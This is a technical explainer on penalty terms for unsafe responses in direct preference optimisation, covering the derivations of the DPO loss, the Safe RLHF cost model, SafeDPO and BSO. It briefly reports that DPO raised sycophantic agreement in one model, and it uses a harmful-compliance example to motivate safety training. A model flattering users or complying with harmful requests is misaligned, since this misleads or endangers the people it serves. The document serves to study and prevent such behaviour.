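# Penalty terms for unsafe responses in direct preference optimisation

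## Direct preference optimisation and why it needs help with safety

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, and a person or another model has judged which response is better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that needs less computation.

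RLHF has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In the second, annotators compare pairs of the model's answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. In the third, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples new answers from the model and adjusts it to raise their scores. DPO keeps the comparisons but drops the reward model and the sampling. It also keeps the optimisation problem behind RLHF. Safety methods built on DPO change either that problem or the loss that follows from it, so the derivation is useful for understanding them.

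### The problem behind the loss

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to $y$ after $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, normally the output of supervised fine-tuning. A reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good a response is. RLHF then looks for the policy that solves

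$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal D$ and responses sampled from the policy. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as they differ more. The constant $\beta>0$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

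This term keeps the policy close to the reference model, but it doesn't measure harm. If the reference model already gives dangerous answers a fair amount of probability, the policy can become much more dangerous while staying close to it.

The problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

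where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first part does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.2, the optimal policy favours the better one by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4 to 1, at $\beta=0.1$, but by only about 1.5 to 1 at $\beta=0.5$. This matters for safety because no finite reward, however low, reduces a response's probability to zero.

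Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

### From comparisons to a loss

The link to human judgments comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ is

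$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a coin toss, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, and the awkward $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood. What is left of the reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the KL term. This is the implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, and each pair has a gap

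$$u_\theta=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

The policy gives the annotator's actual choice the probability $\sigma(u_\theta)$. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[-\log\sigma(u_\theta)\big].$$

DPO is then ordinary binary classification, with the gap between two implicit rewards as the score.

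Cancelling $Z(x)$ also removes any absolute level from the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this doesn't affect the optimum, because adding a function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. But it does matter during training. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens, even if the preferred response is becoming less probable (likelihood displacement, discussed in a later section). The implicit reward also has no threshold below which a response counts as unacceptable. The loss doesn't distinguish a pair in which one answer is slightly better written from a pair in which one answer explains how to hurt somebody.

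The gradient shows what a single training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma(-u_\theta)}_{\text{gradient weight}}\,(g_w-g_l)\Big],$$

where $g_w$ is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ with respect to the parameters and $g_l$ is the same for $y_l$. A step down this gradient pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down. The gradient weight, a number between 0 and 1, scales the push. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has weight 0.5. Once the policy has the pair in the right order by a gap of 2, the weight has dropped to 0.12; if the order is wrong by 2, it is 0.88. At $\beta=0.1$ a gap of 2 means that the two log-ratios differ by 20. So training concentrates on the pairs it still has wrong and gradually leaves the others alone.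 Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight can make the language model degenerate, which is a good reason to be suspicious of any added term that keeps the weight pinned near 1. (Anyone coding the gradient by hand should copy it from the main text of their paper. The appendix has $\sigma(u_\theta)$ in place of $\sigma(-u_\theta)$, which would put the most weight on pairs already in the right order.)

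The DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, with $\beta=0.1$ as the default and 0.5 for summarisation. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The dialogue experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations for training, but GPT-4 scored the answers only for helpfulness, so harmlessness was not tested.

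### DPO in a current training pipeline

Three years later, DPO tends to be one stage among several. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of two fully open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from a group of Swiss public institutions. DPO comes after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. To build a fixed dataset, the team had 24 models answer the prompts, and a large Qwen model scored each answer from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average score became the preferred response and the one with the lowest became the rejected response, which gave 245,898 pairs.

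Only the 70B model trained on this fixed set. Both models then trained with online DPO. For each prompt, the current policy generated new answers, twelve for the 8B model and eight for the 70B. A smaller judge scored them on helpfulness alone, and the best and worst answers formed the pair.

The first stage, on the fixed dataset, uses $\beta = 25$, and the online stage uses $\beta = 0.1$. The first stage's loss is length-normalised, which means it divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. For a 250-token response, a $\beta$ of 25 in this loss is equivalent to 0.1 in a loss without length normalisation. Comparing values of $\beta$ from different reports therefore requires knowing which loss each one uses.

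None of this includes a safety score or a penalty for unsafe responses. The safety average still rose by 3.9 points for the 8B model and 5.4 for the 70B. The 8B model then had a short extra training stage on 8,354 safety prompts, which used a different algorithm and feedback based on the project's published charter. The 70B model was released without this extra stage.

Preference training on general quality can make a model safer, but this probably depends partly on the judge, which is one reason DPO still needs help with safety. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) suspect in *SafeDPO* that GPT-4 favours the safer answer even when asked only which answer is more helpful, and a Qwen judge may well do the same. If so, the preference pairs contain safety judgments that nobody asked for. When human annotators are told to ignore harm, training on their preferences makes the model less safe.

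### Why preference pairs alone do not make a model safe

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal consequences. The other is complete, well organised and does what the user asked. An annotator instructed to rank the two for helpfulness correctly picks the second. In DPO the harmful answer then becomes $y_w$ and the refusal becomes $y_l$, and each training step on this pair, as designed, makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely.

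Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and then ran DPO on helpfulness comparisons from a safety dataset. The harmless ratio, the share of responses that a judge or an automatic scorer counts as safe, fell from 45.25% before DPO to 36% after. The DPO model responded safely only 14.5% of the time to the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with innocent ones that sound dangerous.

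The obvious fix is to discard every pair whose preferred response is unsafe. Kim and colleagues tried that too, and the harmless ratio on the first of those measures was 48.88%, much better than 36% but barely better than the starting point. Filtering stops the training from rewarding harm, but it does little to reduce the harmful responses that the reference model already produces, because a response reliably loses probability only if it appears as the rejected one. DPO on harmlessness comparisons did better, at 73%, but had the lowest helpfulness score of the six models compared.

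Preference pairs can also teach traits that no annotator had in mind, because DPO amplifies whatever differs between the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO data for Olmo 3, an open model, includes 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one, on the heuristic that the larger model's answer is better. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7B Olmo 3 model more than doubled after the DPO stage and remained elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed.

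Even preference pairs made for safety can fail. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three attempts to teach refusal with DPO, none of which reversed the model's compliance with harmful requests. In the second attempt, the training metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests when it generated its own responses. The third used about 28,400 ready-made pairs and did no better. The report attributes the failures to too little data to overcome the model's strong habit of complying.

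Sixteen prompts and one small model are weak evidence, but the failure is consistent with how the DPO loss works. The loss compares two specific texts, so probability taken from one harmful answer can move to a reworded harmful answer instead of to refusals. As the gap between the two texts in each training pair grows, the gradient weight shrinks, and the updates fade whether or not the model has started to refuse. Evaluating a run therefore requires sampling responses to prompts the model has not trained on, because the loss curve can't show whether it has learned to refuse.

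### Safety labels, cost and Safe RLHF

The earlier solution was to collect separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers first label each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed more often on the separate questions (69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety) than when they had to give one overall preference (61.65%).

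The resulting dataset is called PKU-SafeRLHF, and much of the later work on DPO and safety uses a release called PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training and 3,000 test entries. Each entry holds a prompt, two responses, marks for which response is more helpful and which is safer, and a yes-or-no safety label for each response. The labels are independent of the rankings, so both responses in a pair can be unsafe. One of them is still marked as more helpful, and plain DPO trained on the helpfulness rankings will teach the model to favour it.

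From the helpfulness rankings Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model. From the harmlessness data they trained a cost model $c(x,y)$, which should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Write $y_+$ for the more harmful response of a pair, $y_-$ for the less harmful, and $h=+1$ or $-1$ for a harmful or harmless label. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_+)-c(x,y_-)\big)-\log\sigma\big(h_+\,c(x,y_+)\big)-\log\sigma\big(h_-\,c(x,y_-)\big).$$

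The first term is a Bradley–Terry loss that ranks responses by harm instead of quality. The other two make zero the threshold between safe and unsafe responses, which DPO's implicit reward lacks. Two differences in notation can confuse anyone reusing the data or code. The cost data uses $y_w$ for the more harmful response and labels safety as $+1$ or $-1$. Most DPO work uses $y_w$ for the more helpful response and labels unsafe responses 1 and safe ones 0.

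*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to this cost model because a pairwise comparison has to give one of two answers the higher cost, even when both are harmless. In one of its examples, the Safe RLHF model gives a safe response a score of 0.80 and classifies it as "unsafe", while a classifier trained directly on labels gives it 0.05. The objection is sound for a cost model trained only on comparisons. It is weaker against the loss above, whose last two terms are meant to push the costs of both harmless answers below zero, though the example suggests that they do not always succeed.

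With a reward and a cost in hand, safety becomes a constraint. In the form that appears in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the problem is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. Dai and colleagues had wanted a stricter condition, that no response at all should have positive cost, and settled for the average because reinforcement learning can estimate it. Kim and colleagues object that an average leaves room for some harmful responses as long as enough others are very safe.

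The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, so training maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Dai and colleagues interpret this product as a penalty on harm. They update $\lambda$ during training, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it once the policy is safe enough. They also tried seven constant weights between 0.01 and 100. The very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. This result suggests a weakness in DPO, where the penalty is usually a constant set before training.

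Over three rounds of Safe RLHF on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, the share of responses that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, while ratings of helpfulness rose. Researchers also attacked the model between rounds and added the successful prompts to the training data, so some of the improvement came from better data. The method is complex because it requires training two scoring models, sampling responses throughout training, and running PPO with a multiplier that changes as training proceeds.

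### Where a penalty can go in DPO

DPO has no reward model, so there is no reward score from which to subtract a cost for unsafe responses. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways round this. SACPO trains for helpfulness first, then for safety. Constrained DPO and CAN score responses with separate reward and cost models and build new preference pairs from the combined score. These extra models bring back much of the complexity that DPO was meant to remove.

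A more direct method adds a penalty to the training loss and does without the scoring models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) groups DPO variants by the part of the loss they change, and safety penalties can be grouped just as well by where they appear in the loss.

One place to put the penalty is inside $\sigma$, as a safety margin. When one response of a pair is safe and the other unsafe, a constant increases the gap required between their implicit rewards, so the gradient weight stays high for longer. SafeDPO and BSO (Bregman safety optimisation) both do this, using only the pairs and their safety labels.

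A penalty can also be added by including a third response, $y_t$, in the loss alongside $y_w$ and $y_l$. This response is chosen because it is harmful, and training lowers its probability. Unlike a preference pair, this method distinguishes dangerous responses from those that are merely worse, but someone has to find or generate the harmful text.

Another option is to leave the DPO loss unchanged and add a separate term for unsafe responses. This term has its own coefficient and gradient, so it can keep updating the model after the pair's gradient weight has fallen close to zero.

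## Turning a penalty on unsafe responses into a margin in the loss

Of the ways to penalise unsafe responses in DPO, the safety margin is the simplest to derive, because it needs only one change to the optimisation problem behind DPO. Let $s(x,y)$ be the safety label of a response, 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Subtract a constant $C>0$ from the reward of every unsafe response and keep the KL term as it was:

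$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-C\,s(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ measures helpfulness alone, as judged by annotators who ignore harm. All the safety information is in $s$.

### The optimal policy under a penalty

The earlier solution did not depend on what the reward measured, so it carries over. The objective again equals a constant minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence from one particular policy, an identity that *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states for any reward function. That policy is

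$$\pi^*_C(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_C(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-C\,s(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The penalty divides the weight of every unsafe response by $e^{C/\beta}$ and leaves the weights of safe responses unchanged. $Z_C(x)$ then rescales the weights to sum to one. The effect of $C$ therefore depends on $\beta$. $C=3$ makes unsafe responses about 20 times less likely relative to safe ones at $\beta=1$, and about $10^{13}$ times less likely at $\beta=0.1$.

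A small example shows how the probabilities move. Take $\beta=1$ and a prompt with only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal, no penalty | Optimal, $C=3$ | Optimal, $C=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 0.3 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Unsafe answer | 0.5 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.0002 |

For $C=3$, the weights are $0.3e^{1}=0.815$, $0.2e^{0}=0.2$ and $0.5e^{2-3}=0.184$. They sum to 1.199, and dividing by that sum gives the probabilities in the table.

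Without a penalty, optimising for helpfulness raises the probability of the unsafe answer from 0.5 to 0.78. With $C=3$, the unsafe answer has the lowest penalised reward of the three responses, $-1$, but it still gets 15% of the probability because the reference model gave it a probability of 0.5. The safe answer is about four times as likely as the refusal in every column. At the optimum, a penalty on unsafe responses gives refusals no advantage over safe answers, so if a model trained this way refuses harmless requests, the cause is more likely to be the data, the labels or the path that training took.

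### From the penalised reward to the loss

Solving the formula for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_C(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+C\,s(x,y)+\beta\log Z_C(x).$$

The annotators compared the responses for helpfulness, so the Bradley–Terry model applies to $r$ itself and not to the penalised reward. Taking the difference between the two responses cancels $Z_C(x)$. With the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*_C$, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the safety labels of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

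$$\mathcal L_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[-\log\sigma\big(u_\theta+C(s_w-s_l)\big)\big].$$

When both responses have the same safety label, the extra term vanishes, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. If the annotator preferred a safe response to an unsafe one, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(u_\theta-C)$, and the implicit-reward gap has to exceed $C$ before the gradient weight falls below one half. If the annotator preferred the unsafe response, $C$ is added to the gap. The policy can then rank the unsafe response well below the safe one and still fit the annotator's judgement that the unsafe one was more helpful.

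The gradient weight is now $\sigma\big(-u_\theta-C(s_w-s_l)\big)$, while the direction of the update is still $g_w-g_l$. The penalty therefore changes the size of a pair's update but never its direction, so a pair with an unsafe winner always pushes up the probability of the unsafe response.

The unsafe response can lose probability even when most annotators prefer it, because the comparisons that the safe response won get a larger gradient weight. In the example, annotators choose the unsafe answer over the safe one with probability $\sigma(2-1)$, or 73%. With $C=3$, each of those comparisons starts with a gradient weight of 0.05, and each comparison that the safe answer won starts with 0.95. The average push towards the unsafe answer is $0.73\times0.05\approx0.03$, against $0.27\times0.95\approx0.26$ towards the safe one. Training therefore moves towards the safe answer until the two average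 pushes balance, which happens when its implicit reward is higher by 2, the gap in the $C=3$ column of the table. In general, the first step favours the safe response when $C$ exceeds the unsafe response's advantage in reward.

The argument fails without that minority. Suppose the dataset contains a single comparison of these two answers, and the unsafe one won. The loss for that pair is $-\log\sigma(u_\theta+3)$, which keeps falling as the unsafe answer becomes more likely, so the penalty only slows the shift towards that answer. PKU-SafeRLHF has one helpfulness mark per pair, so the opposing effect has to come from other, similar pairs in which the safe response won.

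The derivation predates its use for safety. To stop DPO from producing ever longer answers, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtracted a constant times the number of tokens from the reward. This gave a margin proportional to the difference in length, and they noted that the argument extends to a general regulariser. They also suggested viewing the margin as a learning rate for each example, higher when the shorter answer won. In their experiments, the margin kept answer lengths much closer to those of the reference model. Length is a favourable case, though, because the shorter answer presumably won a large share of the comparisons. In their dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, whereas a safety dataset can be much more one-sided on harmful requests.

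Changing the reference model can produce the same margin. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{-\lambda c}$, where $c$ is its cost, and run standard DPO against the result. Training then targets the reward $r-\beta\lambda c$. With the safety label as the cost and $\lambda=C/\beta$, this is the penalised reward above. The penalty is easy to add to an existing DPO codebase this way, since it only requires subtracting $C/\beta$ from the stored reference log-probability of each unsafe response. Liu and Yan raise $\lambda$ during training whenever the estimated cost on the training pairs goes up, which recovers some of the adaptiveness of the multiplier in Safe RLHF.

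### The hard constraint in SafeDPO

Kim and colleagues derive SafeDPO from the strict condition that the policy give zero probability to every unsafe response, which Safe RLHF had relaxed. They express this condition by setting the reward of every unsafe response to $-\infty$. The optimal policy is then zero on unsafe responses and proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ on safe ones. In the example, it gives probability 0.80 to the safe answer, 0.20 to the refusal and 0 to the unsafe answer.

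Such a policy exists only if the reference model gives safe responses some probability. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that, for every prompt, the safe responses have a total reference probability of at least some $\delta>0$. They call this assumption mild because a refusal is always possible. That seems fair, since a language model with a softmax output gives every text some probability, but the size of $\delta$ still matters. They also assume that rewards lie between a minimum $r_{\min}$ and a maximum $r_{\max}$.

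Their proof goes through the finite penalty. They take the objective with $r-C\,s$ and ask how large $C$ must be to keep the total probability of unsafe responses below a chosen $\epsilon$. In the worst case every unsafe response has the highest possible reward, every safe response has the lowest, and the safe ones start with only $\delta$. The odds of an unsafe response under the optimal policy are then at most

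$$\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}-C}{\beta}\Big).$$

Requiring this to be no greater than $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$C\;\ge\;(r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

In the example, the reward range is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.5, so the bound requires $C\ge6.6$ to keep the unsafe answer below 1%. The exact minimum is 5.9. At the more usual $\beta=0.1$, the two logarithmic terms hardly matter. If safe responses have a reference probability of only 1% and the target is 0.1% unsafe, the two terms add about 1.2 to the reward range.

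The bound is hard to apply because it depends on the reward range, which nobody measures in DPO. The scale of Bradley–Terry rewards is at least interpretable, since a difference of 5 means that annotators prefer the higher-reward response 99.3% of the time. With a range of 5 and the figures just given, the bound would be about 6.2.

The first of Kim and colleagues' three propositions follows from the bound. As $C$ grows without limit, the optimal policy under the finite penalty converges to the optimal policy under the hard constraint. (Anyone checking the proof should note that its first formula for the optimal policy omits the division of $C$ by $\beta$. The lines that lead to the bound include it.)

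#### Flipping and dropping pairs

An infinite penalty makes part of the preference distribution trivial. Whatever the annotators thought of its helpfulness, an unsafe response now loses to a safe one with probability 1. Kim and colleagues use this to replace the unknown preferences under the hard constraint with a simple rewriting of the dataset:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
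- If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

Their second proposition is that the DPO loss on the rewritten dataset equals the DPO loss on the preferences implied by the hard constraint, for any model parameters. If both responses are safe, nothing has changed, so the original label is still valid. If one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe response is always preferred under the constraint, and the swap ensures that the label reflects this.

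The argument is weaker for two unsafe responses. Both rewards are $-\infty$, so the difference between them is undefined. The proof leaves out such pairs on the grounds that unsafe responses have zero weight under the hard constraint. But ordinary models generated the responses in the dataset, and some pairs contain two unsafe responses. Leaving them out is better understood as a convention, which is reasonable for defining the optimum because two responses that should both have probability zero don't need to be ranked.

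When both responses to a prompt are harmful and neither is ever used as a rejected response, no update trains the model directly against them. Some of these prompts are probably the ones the reference model handles worst.

The effect of the swap depends on how often helpfulness and safety conflict. Using a graded safety score instead of the yes-or-no label, Liu and Yan found that the more helpful response had the worse safety score in only 2.5% of 73,907 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Plain DPO on the helpfulness labels left the expected cost almost unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the result in the previous section, where DPO on helpfulness comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K made the model clearly less safe. The two experiments used different numbers of pairs and different measures, and Liu and Yan computed cost on the two responses already in each pair instead of on newly generated ones.

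Counting the conflicts in a dataset before training on it is therefore useful. Liu and Yan propose a diagnostic ratio. Its numerator is the total reduction in cost across pairs whose preferred response has the lower cost, and its denominator is the total increase across pairs whose preferred response has the higher cost. With yes-or-no labels, this is the number of mixed pairs in which the safe response is preferred, divided by the number in which the unsafe response is preferred. A ratio below 1 predicts that plain DPO will initially make the model less safe. The prediction assumes that learning either kind of pair changes the model's behaviour by about the same amount, so it is only a first check.

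#### Why the margin leaves the optimum unchanged

Relabelling alone gives a complete method. Kim and colleagues then add a safety margin $\Delta\ge0$ to strengthen the updates on mixed pairs. On the relabelled dataset $T(\mathcal D)$, the SafeDPO loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SafeDPO}}(\theta;\Delta)=\mathbb{E}_{T(\mathcal D)}\big[-\log\sigma\big(u_\theta-(s_l-s_w)\Delta\big)\big].$$

The third proposition is that every $\Delta$ gives the same set of optimal policies, whereas a larger $C$ changed the optimum in the worked example. The difference comes from the flipping, after which every mixed pair has a safe winner and an unsafe loser, with no comparisons in the other direction to balance them. The loss on such a pair, $-\log\sigma(u_\theta-\Delta)$, keeps falling as the gap grows, so the ideal gap is infinite for any finite $\Delta$. Pairs of safe responses have no margin, and they still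 determine how the remaining probability is divided among the safe responses.

An infinite gap means the unsafe response has a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax cannot produce. The proposition therefore describes a limit that no training run reaches. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), whose method competes with SafeDPO, argue more generally in *Suan* that preference training rarely converges, so the form of the gradient matters more than the location of the optimum.

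For SafeDPO, the gradient weight on a mixed pair is $\sigma(\Delta-u_\theta)$. It stays above one half until the gap $u_\theta$ reaches $\Delta$, and falls to 0.1 at a gap of about $\Delta+2.2$. If updates from the pair become negligible near that gap, the odds of the unsafe response against the safe one have fallen by a factor of roughly $e^{(\Delta+2.2)/\beta}$. So in a finite run $\Delta$ acts much like a finite penalty, even though it has no effect on the theoretical optimum. A very large $\Delta$ keeps the weight near 1 throughout, and Kim and colleagues warn that the output can degenerate as a result.

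Another limitation of the proposition is that it assumes the policy can set the probability of every response independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) establishes the correspondence between rewards and optimal policies for this tabular case, in which each combination of prompt and response has its own parameter, and stresses that a real parametrised model can express only a subset of all possible rewards. Such a model has to trade errors on some preference pairs against errors on others. A larger $\Delta$ gives mixed pairs more influence over that trade-off, so it can change the best achievable policy.

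DPO is also known to work poorly when preferences are certain. The usual source is *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, who propose an alternative method called IPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises their argument that DPO overfits to the comparisons and effectively ignores the KL term when one response always or nearly always wins. Flipping creates this situation in every mixed pair.

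A lower probability is the intended result for the unsafe response, since the hard constraint overrides the KL term for that response anyway. But likelihood displacement can also lower the probability of the safe response. *Preference as Reward* finds the same weakness in IPO, which controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability close to its reference value.

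The invariance to $\Delta$ does not extend to IPO, although Kim and colleagues write that their recipe of relabelling and a margin works with any convex loss of the DPO type, IPO included, and that the guarantees carry over. They leave the experiments to later work. IPO replaces $-\log\sigma$ with a squared error around a fixed target gap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that this discourages the probability ratios from moving far from those of the reference model. Subtracting $\Delta$ from the gap raises the target by $\Delta$. The unsafe response then keeps a positive probability at the optimum, and each increase in $\Delta$ lowers that probability, so $\Delta$ would be a finite penalty in an IPO version of SafeDPO.

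### Bregman safety optimisation and the finite penalty

Nguyen and colleagues call SafeDPO's margin a heuristic, because Kim and colleagues add it to a finished loss and then prove that it does no harm. In BSO the margin follows from the penalised reward with a finite $C$. The derivation begins with the ratio of the optimal probabilities of any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, with safety labels $s_1$ and $s_2$. $Z_C(x)$ cancels, which leaves

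$$\frac{\pi^*_C(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*_C(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\times\left(\frac{p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{p(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\times e^{C(s_2-s_1)/\beta}.$$

The factors on the right are the reference model's ratio, the annotators' odds on helpfulness and a correction for safety. In the example with $C=3$, these are 1.67, 2.72 and 0.05 for the unsafe answer relative to the safe one. Their product is 0.23, which equals 0.15 divided by 0.68 up to rounding. A policy with the right ratio for every pair of responses must be $\pi^*_C$, because its probabilities must also sum to one.

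Training can therefore aim at the ratios directly. Nguyen and colleagues take $y_1$ to be the preferred response $y_w$ and $y_2$ the rejected response $y_l$, and rearrange the equation so that the annotators' odds stand alone on one side:

$$R_{\text{data}}=\frac{p(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}{p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)},\qquad R_\theta=e^{-(u_\theta+C(s_w-s_l))}.$$

When the two are equal for every pair, the policy is optimal. BSO measures how far apart they are with a Bregman divergence, which is defined by a strictly convex function $\varphi$ called the generator. The divergence between $a$ and $b$ is $\varphi(a)-\varphi(b)-\varphi'(b)(a-b)$, the height at $a$ of the curve $\varphi$ above the tangent drawn at $b$. It is zero only when $a=b$.

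$R_{\text{data}}$ is unknown, because a dataset contains individual choices and not the odds behind them. But in the average over comparisons, multiplying by $R_{\text{data}}$ has the same effect as exchanging the winner and the loser, which turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$. Apart from a constant, the divergence then equals a loss that needs only the policy, the reference model and the labels:

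$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(R_\theta)R_\theta-\varphi(R_\theta)-\varphi'(1/R_\theta)\big].$$

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the loss's minimiser is $\pi^*_C$ for every valid generator, provided that the model has enough capacity and the data cover every possible pair of responses. One choice of generator, $\varphi(R)=\tfrac12\big[R\log R-(1+R)\log(1+R)\big]$, reduces the loss to $\log(1+R_\theta)$, which equals $-\log\sigma\big(u_\theta+C(s_w-s_l)\big)$, the loss derived above by direct substitution.

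Other generators keep the optimum but change how strongly each pair affects training. The logistic generator weights a pair's update by $R_\theta/(1+R_\theta)$, DPO's gradient weight, which cannot exceed 1. Nguyen and colleagues think this cap limits the influence of pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. They prefer the scaled Basu power divergence, whose weight is $(R_\theta^{1+\lambda}+R_\theta^{-\lambda})/4$. (This $\lambda$ is a shape parameter, unrelated to the multipliers mentioned earlier.) The weight equals 0.5 at $R_\theta=1$, as in DPO, and grows without limit as $R_\theta$ increases further.

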